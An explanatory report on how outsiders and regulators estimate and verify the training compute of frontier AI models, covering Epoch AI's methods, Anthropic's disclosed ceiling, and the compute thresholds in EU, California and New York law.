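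On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released the pre-training loss of its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic followed on December 4 with losses that fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Outsiders can't infer compute from loss alone, because better methods can lower a model's loss without extra compute. They also can't compare the two companies' curves directly, because the companies measure loss on different texts. Anthropic had already proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, reporting how it allocates compute across the company, but a company-wide split doesn't give the total for any one model.

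### Epoch AI's rules for its database

Epoch AI records a developer's own compute figure when there is one. Otherwise, it calculates the number of operations from the model's design and data if it knows enough about them, or estimates it from the chips and hours used if it doesn't. When those details are also scarce, it bases its estimate on benchmark scores or on plausible ranges for the size and length of the run.

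Epoch AI often has to fill in missing facts. If nobody knows which chips Google used, it may assume the generation of Google's own chips that was current that year. It takes utilization from comparable models of the same period, and it can often guess the number format, which was typically FP32 before 2019. A language model helps sort the database by number format, and it got 4% wrong in a test on 192 models.

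When a developer builds on an existing model, the database's main compute column includes the base model's training, and fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Later training counts as fine-tuning if the developers call it that, or if they clearly used a pre-trained model in a distinct phase. For Composer 2, classing all of Cursor's own training as fine-tuning would leave about three-quarters of the compute out of the main column.

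The database is also incomplete at both ends of the compute range. Epoch AI has no estimate for most recent closed models, and it warns that models with less compute are less likely to meet its criteria for notable models or to have public documentation. A count of models above a modest compute threshold will therefore be too low.

Each estimate gets a confidence rating, which corresponds to a 90% interval. The last column shows the interval each rating gives for a hypothetical model estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

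| Rating | 90% interval | Typical case | Range for the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | everything reported, or only utilization missing | 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Likely | within 10 times | several details unclear, such as number format | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | within 31 times | GPT-4, estimated from secondhand reports | 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ |

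A speculative estimate can only sort models into very broad classes, because its interval covers a thousandfold range. Each model's rating reflects the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with a well-documented compute figure can therefore have a poor rating because its dataset size is unknown.

### Reading compute off benchmark scores

If a developer reveals nothing about a model's design, data or chips, anyone can still test the model. Epoch AI's procedure starts with models whose training compute is known, such as the Llama 3 family, and collects their scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from zero, steepens in the middle and flattens as scores near 100%:

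score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Turning the formula round gives the compute that corresponds to a score:

x = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

Suppose the fit for one benchmark gives m = 25 and k = 1.5, and a closed model scores 70%. Then x is 25.56, which corresponds to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On another benchmark, with m = 24.5 and k = 2, the model scores 80%, which gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

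Epoch AI then cross-validates the result by holding out some of the scores and checking that the estimates stay reasonable. If it knows anything about the developer's chips, it combines that with the benchmark evidence.

Scores near the top of a benchmark are nearly useless for estimating compute. On the 70% benchmark, moving from 50% to 52% raises the estimate by 13%, but moving from 95% to 97% more than doubles it, and differences in how the test is run can easily change a score by two points.

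The bigger problem is that the method treats every gain in score as the result of more compute. On the same invented curve, o1's gain over GPT-4o on the GPQA science questions would look like a sevenfold increase in compute, when the real increase was probably under 10%. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting the curves only to models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used models about as efficient as Llama 3 or more so.

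That restriction is harder to meet now that reinforcement learning drives so much progress. Anthropic has an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137 on it and o3 a score of 149, so a benchmark fit would assign more compute to o3, even though GPT-4.5 has the lower pre-training loss. Three Claude Sonnet models, from 3.5 to 3.7, have the same loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5, so most of those gains probably came from later training.

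Epoch AI tells researchers not to use compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores to study how compute affects those scores, because each estimated model sits on the fitted curve by construction. Adding ten such models to a chart would make the relationship look stronger without adding any evidence for it. The chart would also hide better methods. If a developer found a way to score 70% with a third of the compute, the fit would still assign its model 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI records the method behind every compute figure so that users can filter these estimates out.

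### Working from chips, running time and prices

When a developer hasn't disclosed chip-hours, outsiders can use its public remarks about chips to estimate training compute. Elon Musk said that Grok 3 used 15 times the compute of Grok 2, while an xAI team member said 10 times. Musk also said that xAI trained Grok 2 on fewer than 8,000 GPUs, so the larger multiple may refer to chips and the smaller one to operations. If Grok 2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the tenfold figure implies about 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization would need about three months to perform that many operations in a 16-bit format. That is a plausible length for a training run, but it doesn't confirm the estimate, because nobody outside xAI knew how long the run took.

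A developer's total chip supply is much less informative about the size of a training run, because it sets only an upper limit and developers can stay far below it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours at 35% utilization. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to finish such a run in about three days if every chip worked on it. Total spending is no better a guide. At $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost $160 million, less than 2% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

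Outsiders can use a model's price to roughly estimate its size, and from that its training compute. Vladimir Nesov, whose guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models is mentioned earlier, reasons this way in a reply to backslashN. The cost of serving a token is roughly proportional to the model's active parameters divided by the utilization of the chips that serve it. An outsider can estimate that ratio from the price and an assumed profit margin. Assuming a utilization then gives the number of active parameters, N. Multiplying N by an assumed number of training tokens per parameter gives the number of training tokens, D, and 6ND gives the training compute.

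The table follows Nesov's old and new assumptions, with the arithmetic filled in.

| Active parameters | Utilization when serving | Parameters ÷ utilization | Training tokens per parameter | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 billion | 0.65 | 1.0 trillion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 325 billion | 0.30 | 1.1 trillion | 120 | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 450 billion | 0.40 | 1.1 trillion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

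All three models would cost about the same to serve, so the price can't be used to tell them apart, yet their training compute estimates differ by a factor of four. Errors in the model's size, N, grow quickly because the number of tokens also depends on N, so overestimating N by 40% roughly doubles the compute estimate. Nesov now favours the last row, but switched to it only after Anthropic published a ceiling.

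### Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic claimed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The claim appeared on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, alongside Kaplan (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer. The page replies to an OpenAI proposal that labs use pre-training loss to decide when to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same claim on social media and later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

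McCandlish applies the ceiling to most of the Claude models "we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier, so the models below it are not all small. Some released models may still exceed it, and small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku count towards the majority as much as large ones do. The claim does not cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. 机器之心 describes three of these, dated August, September and November 2026. The latest scores 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

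Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Some of the Opus 4 models probably used less than that. If so, the old guess for those models was at least three times too high, and perhaps much more, since Anthropic added that many models used considerably less. The revised guess of 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would leave up to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for post-training.

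| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ | Anthropic's statement |
| Opus 4 models | 3 × 10²⁶, later about 7 × 10²⁵ | Nesov's guesses, pre-training only |
| Grok 3 | about 3 × 10²⁶ | xAI's remarks about Grok 2 and its chips |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, from xAI's public statements |
| Mythos Preview | about 10²⁷ | outside guess |
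| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | *New York Times* figure |

Only the top row comes from the developer, and it gives an upper limit rather than an amount. The guess for Mythos Preview is consistent with that limit. The limit also doesn't show how much compute Anthropic needed to produce these models. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, and most counting rules would exclude Mythos 5's training from Opus 4.8's total. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

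Kaplan also argues that better methods now account for most gains in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is right, outsiders who infer compute from benchmark scores will overestimate it by more each year. Nesov is less sure that compute per run will stop mattering. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods make each operation three times as effective, matching Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pre-training run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a 16-bit format. The earlier guess was 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in an 8-bit format.

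### The case for publishing, and the case against

*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), published by Our World in Data, argues that companies should have to publish training compute for every model. Companies already have these figures and could release them the same day, while other kinds of openness, such as reporting security incidents, may need new systems. The article cites AI leaders' own statements in support, including a promise by OpenAI's Sam Altman to be "extremely transparent" and a statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the public "deserves to know what is going on".

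The main argument for disclosing compute figures, which Ritchie also makes, is that they would help separate gains from compute and gains from know-how. Bachler compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when it mattered whether output was growing because people worked longer hours, which has an obvious limit, or because machines let each worker produce more. Kaplan's claim that compute is a poor guide to capability doesn't weaken this argument, because outsiders can test capability themselves but lack the compute figures to compare it with. Estimates from benchmark scores can't fill this gap, because they already assume how capability depends on compute.

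Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's summary of the article, objects that companies will count FLOP in different ways, so their figures won't be comparable. Anthropic's statement supports his objection, since readers needed a separate post to learn that it included post-training. The problem seems fixable if companies also state which stages of training, which generated data and which number formats they counted. Even without those details, a company's figure that is wrong by a factor of two would be far better than an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 31.

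Developers mostly give competition as their reason for secrecy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that releasing the ceiling had a competitive downside but thought the issue had become too important to keep quiet about. Anthropic protects other information more strictly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

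The worry is reasonable for compute too. Someone who can estimate a model's size from its price can divide the training compute by six times the number of active parameters to get the number of training tokens. At 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 450 billion active parameters, that is 27 trillion tokens, from which a rival could see how Anthropic balanced data against model size. Nesov drew such conclusions about Opus 4 from the ceiling alone. An exact total would make them more precise, while a total rounded to one significant figure would reveal less and still answer most of Bachler's question. Meta and DeepSeek already publish more than that, although they also release their models' weights and so have less left to protect.

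## Legal rules for calculating training compute

Developers may be legally required to calculate their training compute even if they don't publish it. The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide when an AI model's developer has extra duties. California and New York each define in a single sentence what to count, while the EU has a regulation, explanatory recitals, and guidelines with formulas and worked examples.

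### What "cumulative" means in the AI Act

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The article doesn't define "cumulative". Recital 111, in the explanatory text before the articles, includes the compute a developer uses to make a model more capable before releasing it. Its examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data.

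Neither text gives a formula or an error margin, so the European Commission supplied both in its 2025 guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The recital counts compute only up to deployment, but the guidelines also count the provider's later training. The Commission treats that training as part of the same model, so it asks providers to track compute throughout the model's life. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later trains it using another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model passes the threshold under the guidelines but not under a literal reading of the recital.

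The Digital Omnibus on AI has since amended the EU AI Act and became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the Omnibus as a response to problems such as missing technical standards and the need to set up national authorities. A future standard could set a single method for calculating compute, but the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by that date. Mayer Brown dates the compute guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025.

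### Two definitions of training compute

The European Commission defines training compute for an ordinary general-purpose model as the compute that contributes directly to updates of the model's weights. For a model with systemic risk, and for checking whether a model belongs in that group, it uses cumulative compute, meaning all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The two definitions can give different totals for the same model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data and 10²⁴ for fine-tuning. The weight updates account for 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the cumulative total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer has to work out the cumulative total first, because it determines which definition applies. It also affects other companies that modify the model, since the one-third rule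 would use the larger figure.

The cumulative amount excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, if they are purely diagnostic. The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning rollouts. These belong in the cumulative amount under the general rule, but it is unclear whether generating them contributes "directly" to weight updates. A model with 9 × 10²² FLOP of training passes and 2 × 10²² FLOP of rollouts exceeds 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission considers a model general-purpose, only if the rollouts count.

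### Any method, within 30%

Providers may use any method to estimate compute. The European Commission describes the two main methods, one based on hardware and the other on architecture, and asks for a figure that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. The margin is a share of the reported figure, so a report of 10²⁵ FLOP covers true values from 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵. Because the rule relies on the provider's own judgement, an honest estimate that later proves 40% wrong doesn't necessarily break it.

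A developer with good logs can easily meet this standard, but one that guesses might not. An estimate that assumes 40% utilization is within the margin if the true figure lies between 28% and 52%. Beam's utilization was about 14% after allowing for interruptions, which is below that range.

The Commission's hardware formula can use up part of the error margin by itself. For a cluster with several types of chip, it uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type, and an average utilization. If a developer runs 10,000 A100s at 50% utilization and 10,000 H100s at 30%, the average peak is 650 trillion FLOP/s and the simple average of utilization is 40%. Multiplying these averages overstates the compute by 15%. Calculating the compute separately for each chip type removes the error.

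Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. When they notify the Commission that a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, they give the total to two significant figures and describe any approximations. A notified figure of 2.3 × 10²⁵ is less precise than it looks, because the 30% margin of error allows the actual total to be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

A provider below that threshold doesn't have to notify anyone, but it still has to keep records. Erben and colleagues explain that the technical documentation for a general-purpose model must include the compute used, the training time and the energy consumption, and that regulators can request it. The Act exempts free, open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. The developer of an open model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have no compute record for a regulator to inspect.

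### The 10²³ criterion in two calculations

The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission based this threshold on eight unnamed models, most with between 600 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Its compute calculations for two of these models illustrate the two methods.

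Model A is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² = 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Model B generates images and has 1 billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 A100-hours, and the Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilization:

200,000 × 3,600 s × 300 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.50 = 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

Model A is the largest of the eight models but falls below the 10²³ FLOP threshold, and adding the full 30% margin would raise its total only to 9.8 × 10²² FLOP. Model B exceeds the threshold only because of the assumed utilization. At 40%, its total would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission rounds Model B's total to 10²³, which hides how close it is to the threshold. Another of the eight has only 600 million parameters but reaches 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

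The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still be general-purpose. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation, when it decided that several smaller models in its earlier list were research projects and didn't represent the models the Act is meant to cover.

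### When a developer knows it will pass 10²⁵

Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model passes the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The rule covers future totals because, according to Recital 112, training takes so much planning, including reserving chips, that a provider can know the total before training finishes. The Commission therefore asks providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring cumulative compute.

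Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer learns more about the final total.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | approximate model size, most compute available |
| 2. Architecture design | 1 to 3 months before | design, rough size, amount of data |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | tested design and training settings |
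| 4. Commitment of resources | days to 2 weeks before | final configuration, reserved chips |
| 5. Start of training | day 0 | first measurements of real compute use |
| 6. End of training | 2 to 6 months after the start | final total |

They recommend notification at point 4, when the developer has a reliable estimate but hasn't yet spent most of the compute. But the two-week limit allows notification after training has started. A developer that commits its chips three days before training starts could notify the Commission on the eleventh day of the run and still be on time.

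A single point also doesn't suit every plan. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP knows at point 1 that it will pass the threshold, because even a threefold overestimate would leave the total at 1.7 × 10²⁵. A developer planning 1.1 × 10²⁵ may not know until training is well under way. The Commission seems to allow for this, since it says notification may be due once a provider can reasonably foresee that passing the threshold is "reasonably likely". This is a lower standard than the "reasonable certainty" Erben and colleagues discuss, and the Commission doesn't say what probability it requires.

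The six points assume one large run. A developer that keeps training an existing model has no single moment of commitment, so Erben and colleagues suggest notification when it commits to a training programme that is expected to pass the threshold within a set period. If one company continues training another company's model, they suggest notification once the combined compute is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

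After notifying, a provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it has to meet its obligations while the Commission considers the argument. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected any developer already training or planning such a model for release after that date to notify it within two weeks.

### California and New York

US federal regulators were using a training-compute threshold from Executive Order 14110 when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California enacted its own threshold in September 2025 in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is roughly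 what the EU calls a general-purpose model.

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, experiments or failed runs, and it gives no method for calculating the total and no error margin. A developer could reasonably read "computing for" reinforcement learning to include the rollouts, but it is much less clear whether generating synthetic data is part of a training run.

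Counting integer operations closes the gap that one-bit networks may create in the EU's rules. But read literally, a rule that does this also counts the integer operations that ordinary processors perform during training, such as when they run code to check answers.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. A developer can therefore be covered from the first day of a run it expects to exceed the threshold, but planning the run isn't enough. In the EU, the duty to notify can begin before training does.

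The wording about who used the compute is a problem when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 8 × 10²⁵ of its own. If the original run counts, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model. But the company used only 8 × 10²⁵, so on a literal reading it isn't a frontier developer. Under the EU's one-third rule, the same company would be the provider of the new model.

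Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models equals California's threshold for a "frontier model". If Anthropic counted the same work as the law does, these models don't meet the legal definition, although some of them advanced the frontier.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the calculation is and whether outsiders can verify it.

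New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set thresholds in dollars as well as operations. According to JD Supra, the first signed version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. An early version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have had developers use the rental method, calculating compute cost from average US cloud prices at the start of training.

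A cost test can treat models with the same operation count differently. A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, priced earlier at $160 million in a 16-bit format, would cost about $80 million in an 8-bit format. New York would have covered a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations in the 16-bit format but not in the 8-bit format. Under the same 16-bit assumptions, the $5 million limit for distilled models corresponds to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the main threshold.

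The legislature then removed both the dollar threshold and the rule on distilled models (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and its effective date is January 1, 2027 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the list of training stages.

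New York's rules could make the calculation more specific. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which decides what information it contains. The office could ask for a compute figure and the method behind it. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would add third-party checks of compliance.

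### The rules compared

| | EU, systemic risk | EU, general-purpose model | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | over 10²⁵ | over 10²³ | over 10²⁶ |
| Unit | floating-point operations | floating-point operations | integer or floating-point operations |
| Stages included | all compute that contributed to capabilities | compute directly contributing to weight updates | original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications |
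| Synthetic data | generation counts unless the data are public | generation doesn't count | not mentioned |
| Error margin | 30% | 30% | none given |
| Who calculates | provider | provider | not specified, in practice the developer |
| When | before pre-training, then throughout the model's life | no set date | from the start of training, if the developer intends to pass the threshold |

### A model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

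If a developer estimates that a planned language model will use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of cumulative training compute, with an uncertainty of 30%, the true total could be from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under the EU's systemic-risk rules, the European Commission compares the estimate itself with the 10²⁵ threshold, without adding the margin. The estimate is below the threshold, so the developer doesn't have to notify the Commission on that basis, but it has to monitor the total. If the 30% margin is a 90% interval and errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true total exceeds 10²⁵ is about 27%. Whether that makes passing the threshold "reasonably likely" is debatable. If measurements during training raise the expected total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, the two-week notification period starts then.

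A developer's free choice of method can also determine whether it must notify. If counting operations gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and counting chip-hours gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, the developer could defend either figure because they are within 30% of each other, but only the higher one would require notification. To be sure of staying below 10²⁵, a developer would have to keep its estimate under about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

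Even the low end of the range is 63 times the EU's criterion of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models. The model generates language, so the Commission would consider it general-purpose unless it could do only a narrow set of tasks.

Under California's law and New York's amended law, the model isn't a frontier model, because even the top of the range is less than an eighth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold. The uncertainty would matter for an estimate of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, where a 30% error could put the true total at 1.17 × 10²⁶. Neither law provides a margin for error, so the model's classification would depend on how many operations the training actually used. If the developer had also used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to generate private synthetic data, its status could depend on whether a court treated that work as part of training.

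The model would have been far below the main threshold in New York's law as first signed. But 9 × 10²⁴ operations cost about $14 million at $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization in a 16-bit format, which is enough that the law would have covered the model if the developer had distilled it from a frontier model.

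## Checking a developer's stated figure

Legal thresholds depend on figures that developers calculate themselves, including developers that would prefer to stay under 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues distinguish two problems for a regulator: a developer may report too little compute for a model, or may not report the model at all. Most available checks address under-reporting, because they need a stated figure to compare with other evidence.

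### Testing the model

The least intrusive check requires only model access from the developer. A regulator runs benchmarks on the model and estimates how much training compute would normally produce its scores, using curves fitted to models of known compute. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that seem clearly below a threshold.

If a developer states that it trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the model's benchmark scores match those of models trained with 10²⁶, the regulator has a reason to ask questions. Distillation and better training methods also raise scores, so the mismatch doesn't prove the stated figure is wrong, and a smaller gap would be weak evidence.

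### Comparing two estimates

A regulator can also ask for both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate. Erben and colleagues accept that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. For gaps in between, they propose that the regulator ask for the inputs, such as the number of tokens, chips and hours.

A margin of a factor of two is too wide to settle cases near a threshold. For example, honest estimates of 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP differ by a factor of two but fall on opposite sides of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The regulator also needs the developer's measured utilization, because assuming utilization in the usual range would overstate Beam's compute by up to 3.9 times.

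This comparison can expose mistakes and omitted stages of training. As Erben and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot expose deliberate false reporting, because all the inputs come from the developer.

### Adding the electricity bill

A utility bill or meter reading can check a developer's figure independently of the training software. A site uses 0.90 to 1.38 kWh per H100-hour, so dividing its electricity use by that rate gives chip-hours. Utilization is also uncertain, so electricity alone can reveal only errors larger than about a factor of 2.5.

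Suppose a developer says it used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens. It says the run took 30 days on 8,000 H100s in a 16-bit format. The site's electricity bill for those 30 days is $1.5 million, at $0.10 per kWh.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute from the design | 6 × 100 billion × 13.3 trillion | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Stated chip-hours | 8,000 × 30 × 24 | 5.76 million |
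| Most those chips could do | 5.76 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² | 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Implied utilization | 8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2.05 × 10²⁵ | 39% |
| Electricity | $1.5 million ÷ $0.10 | 15 GWh |
| Chip-hours that electricity could supply | 15 GWh ÷ 0.90 to 1.38 kWh | 10.9 to 16.7 million |
| Implied utilization over those hours | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 10.9 to 16.7 million hours | 13% to 21% |

The stated token count, chip count and training time are consistent with each other, and 39% is an ordinary utilization rate. But the site used two to three times as much electricity as the stated run needed. If all of that electricity was used to train this model at 39% utilization, training took between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

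The bill doesn't prove that the developer under-reported. Other projects may have shared the site, and Beam's real utilization was only 13% to 14%, so even the lowest rate in the table is possible. But the inspector now knows to ask for a record of everything else that ran there during those 30 days.

The AI Act requires developers to document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. An energy estimate can't verify a compute figure if the developer calculated both from the same chip-hours, because the two will always agree. Metered data are better, and inspectors can compare them with the measurements in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), which recorded the power of H100s ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, and scaled the results up to a whole data centre. However, even tamper-detecting power meters can't reveal what the chips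 were computing, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

### Cloud companies' records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which record that use for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues describe how a regulator could use these records to infer the type of work a customer is doing and the customer's compute budget. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks suggests a large training run. Multiplying the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilization gives the compute budget.

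The budget is only an upper limit on the size of a run, because the customer may have used the chips for other work. It can reveal that a stated figure is higher than the chips could have delivered. A figure that is too low shows up only as chip-hours without a declared use, so the regulator also has to ask what those hours were used for.

Researchers call this compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes the ideal as declared uses that add up to 100% of the compute the chips performed. If the developer in the example had rented 16 million H100-hours over a quarter, it would have to explain the 10.2 million that the stated run didn't use.

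Even an honest developer's declared compute won't exactly match the operations its chips performed, partly because of recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Recomputing every activation once adds only a third, so a 50% gap would require more repeated work. Among other options, Baker and colleagues describe capping the number of operations that chips may perform for each operation the model needs. With a cap of 1.5, a developer whose chips performed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to declare uses totaling at least 2 × 10²⁵.

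An inspector also has to confirm that the other declared uses were real. For inference, this can take little compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes rerunning a sample of a model's answers. It considers traffic on the scale of OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many companies' models, at about 4 × 10²³ FLOP of inference a day. Rerunning the sample would take 0.001% of that compute, or 0.16% in the most demanding case. The paper estimates that this would require 3 to 275 server processors, though the upper figure should be about 460 at the 60% utilization it assumes.

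A cloud provider's records are more independent than the developer's own, but the difference is smaller when the two companies belong to the same group, as at Google. The EU also faces legal obstacles to obtaining these records. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and suggest that developers could volunteer their cloud providers' records as proof of compliance.

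### Reports from employees

Employees can reveal errors of any size, including ones that leave no trace in electricity or billing records, such as leaving synthetic data out of the total. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool. Erben and colleagues propose extending protection to staff at cloud companies, who may see a run's true size. A regulator can't rely on receiving such reports, and their absence doesn't show whether a figure is right.

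### Training records that an inspector can partly rerun

Evidence from the computation itself would be stronger proof. In an early scheme, Proof-of-Learning, developers saved intermediate states of a model and recorded which data it processed between them. A verifier could then repeat selected updates and compare the results. In 2023, Shavit proposed extending monitoring to the hardware. According to Erben and colleagues' summary, chips would log their activity, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and the chips would be tracked through the supply chain.

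*SciCheck* (2026) is a recent version of the rerun idea. The developer divides a run into short segments and saves the model's state at the start and end of each one, along with a list of the data used. It then publishes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the saved states that would change if anyone altered them. After the fingerprint is published, a random draw decides which segments the verifier will check. The verifier reruns those segments and compares how far the result is from the recorded weights with how far the weights moved during the segment.

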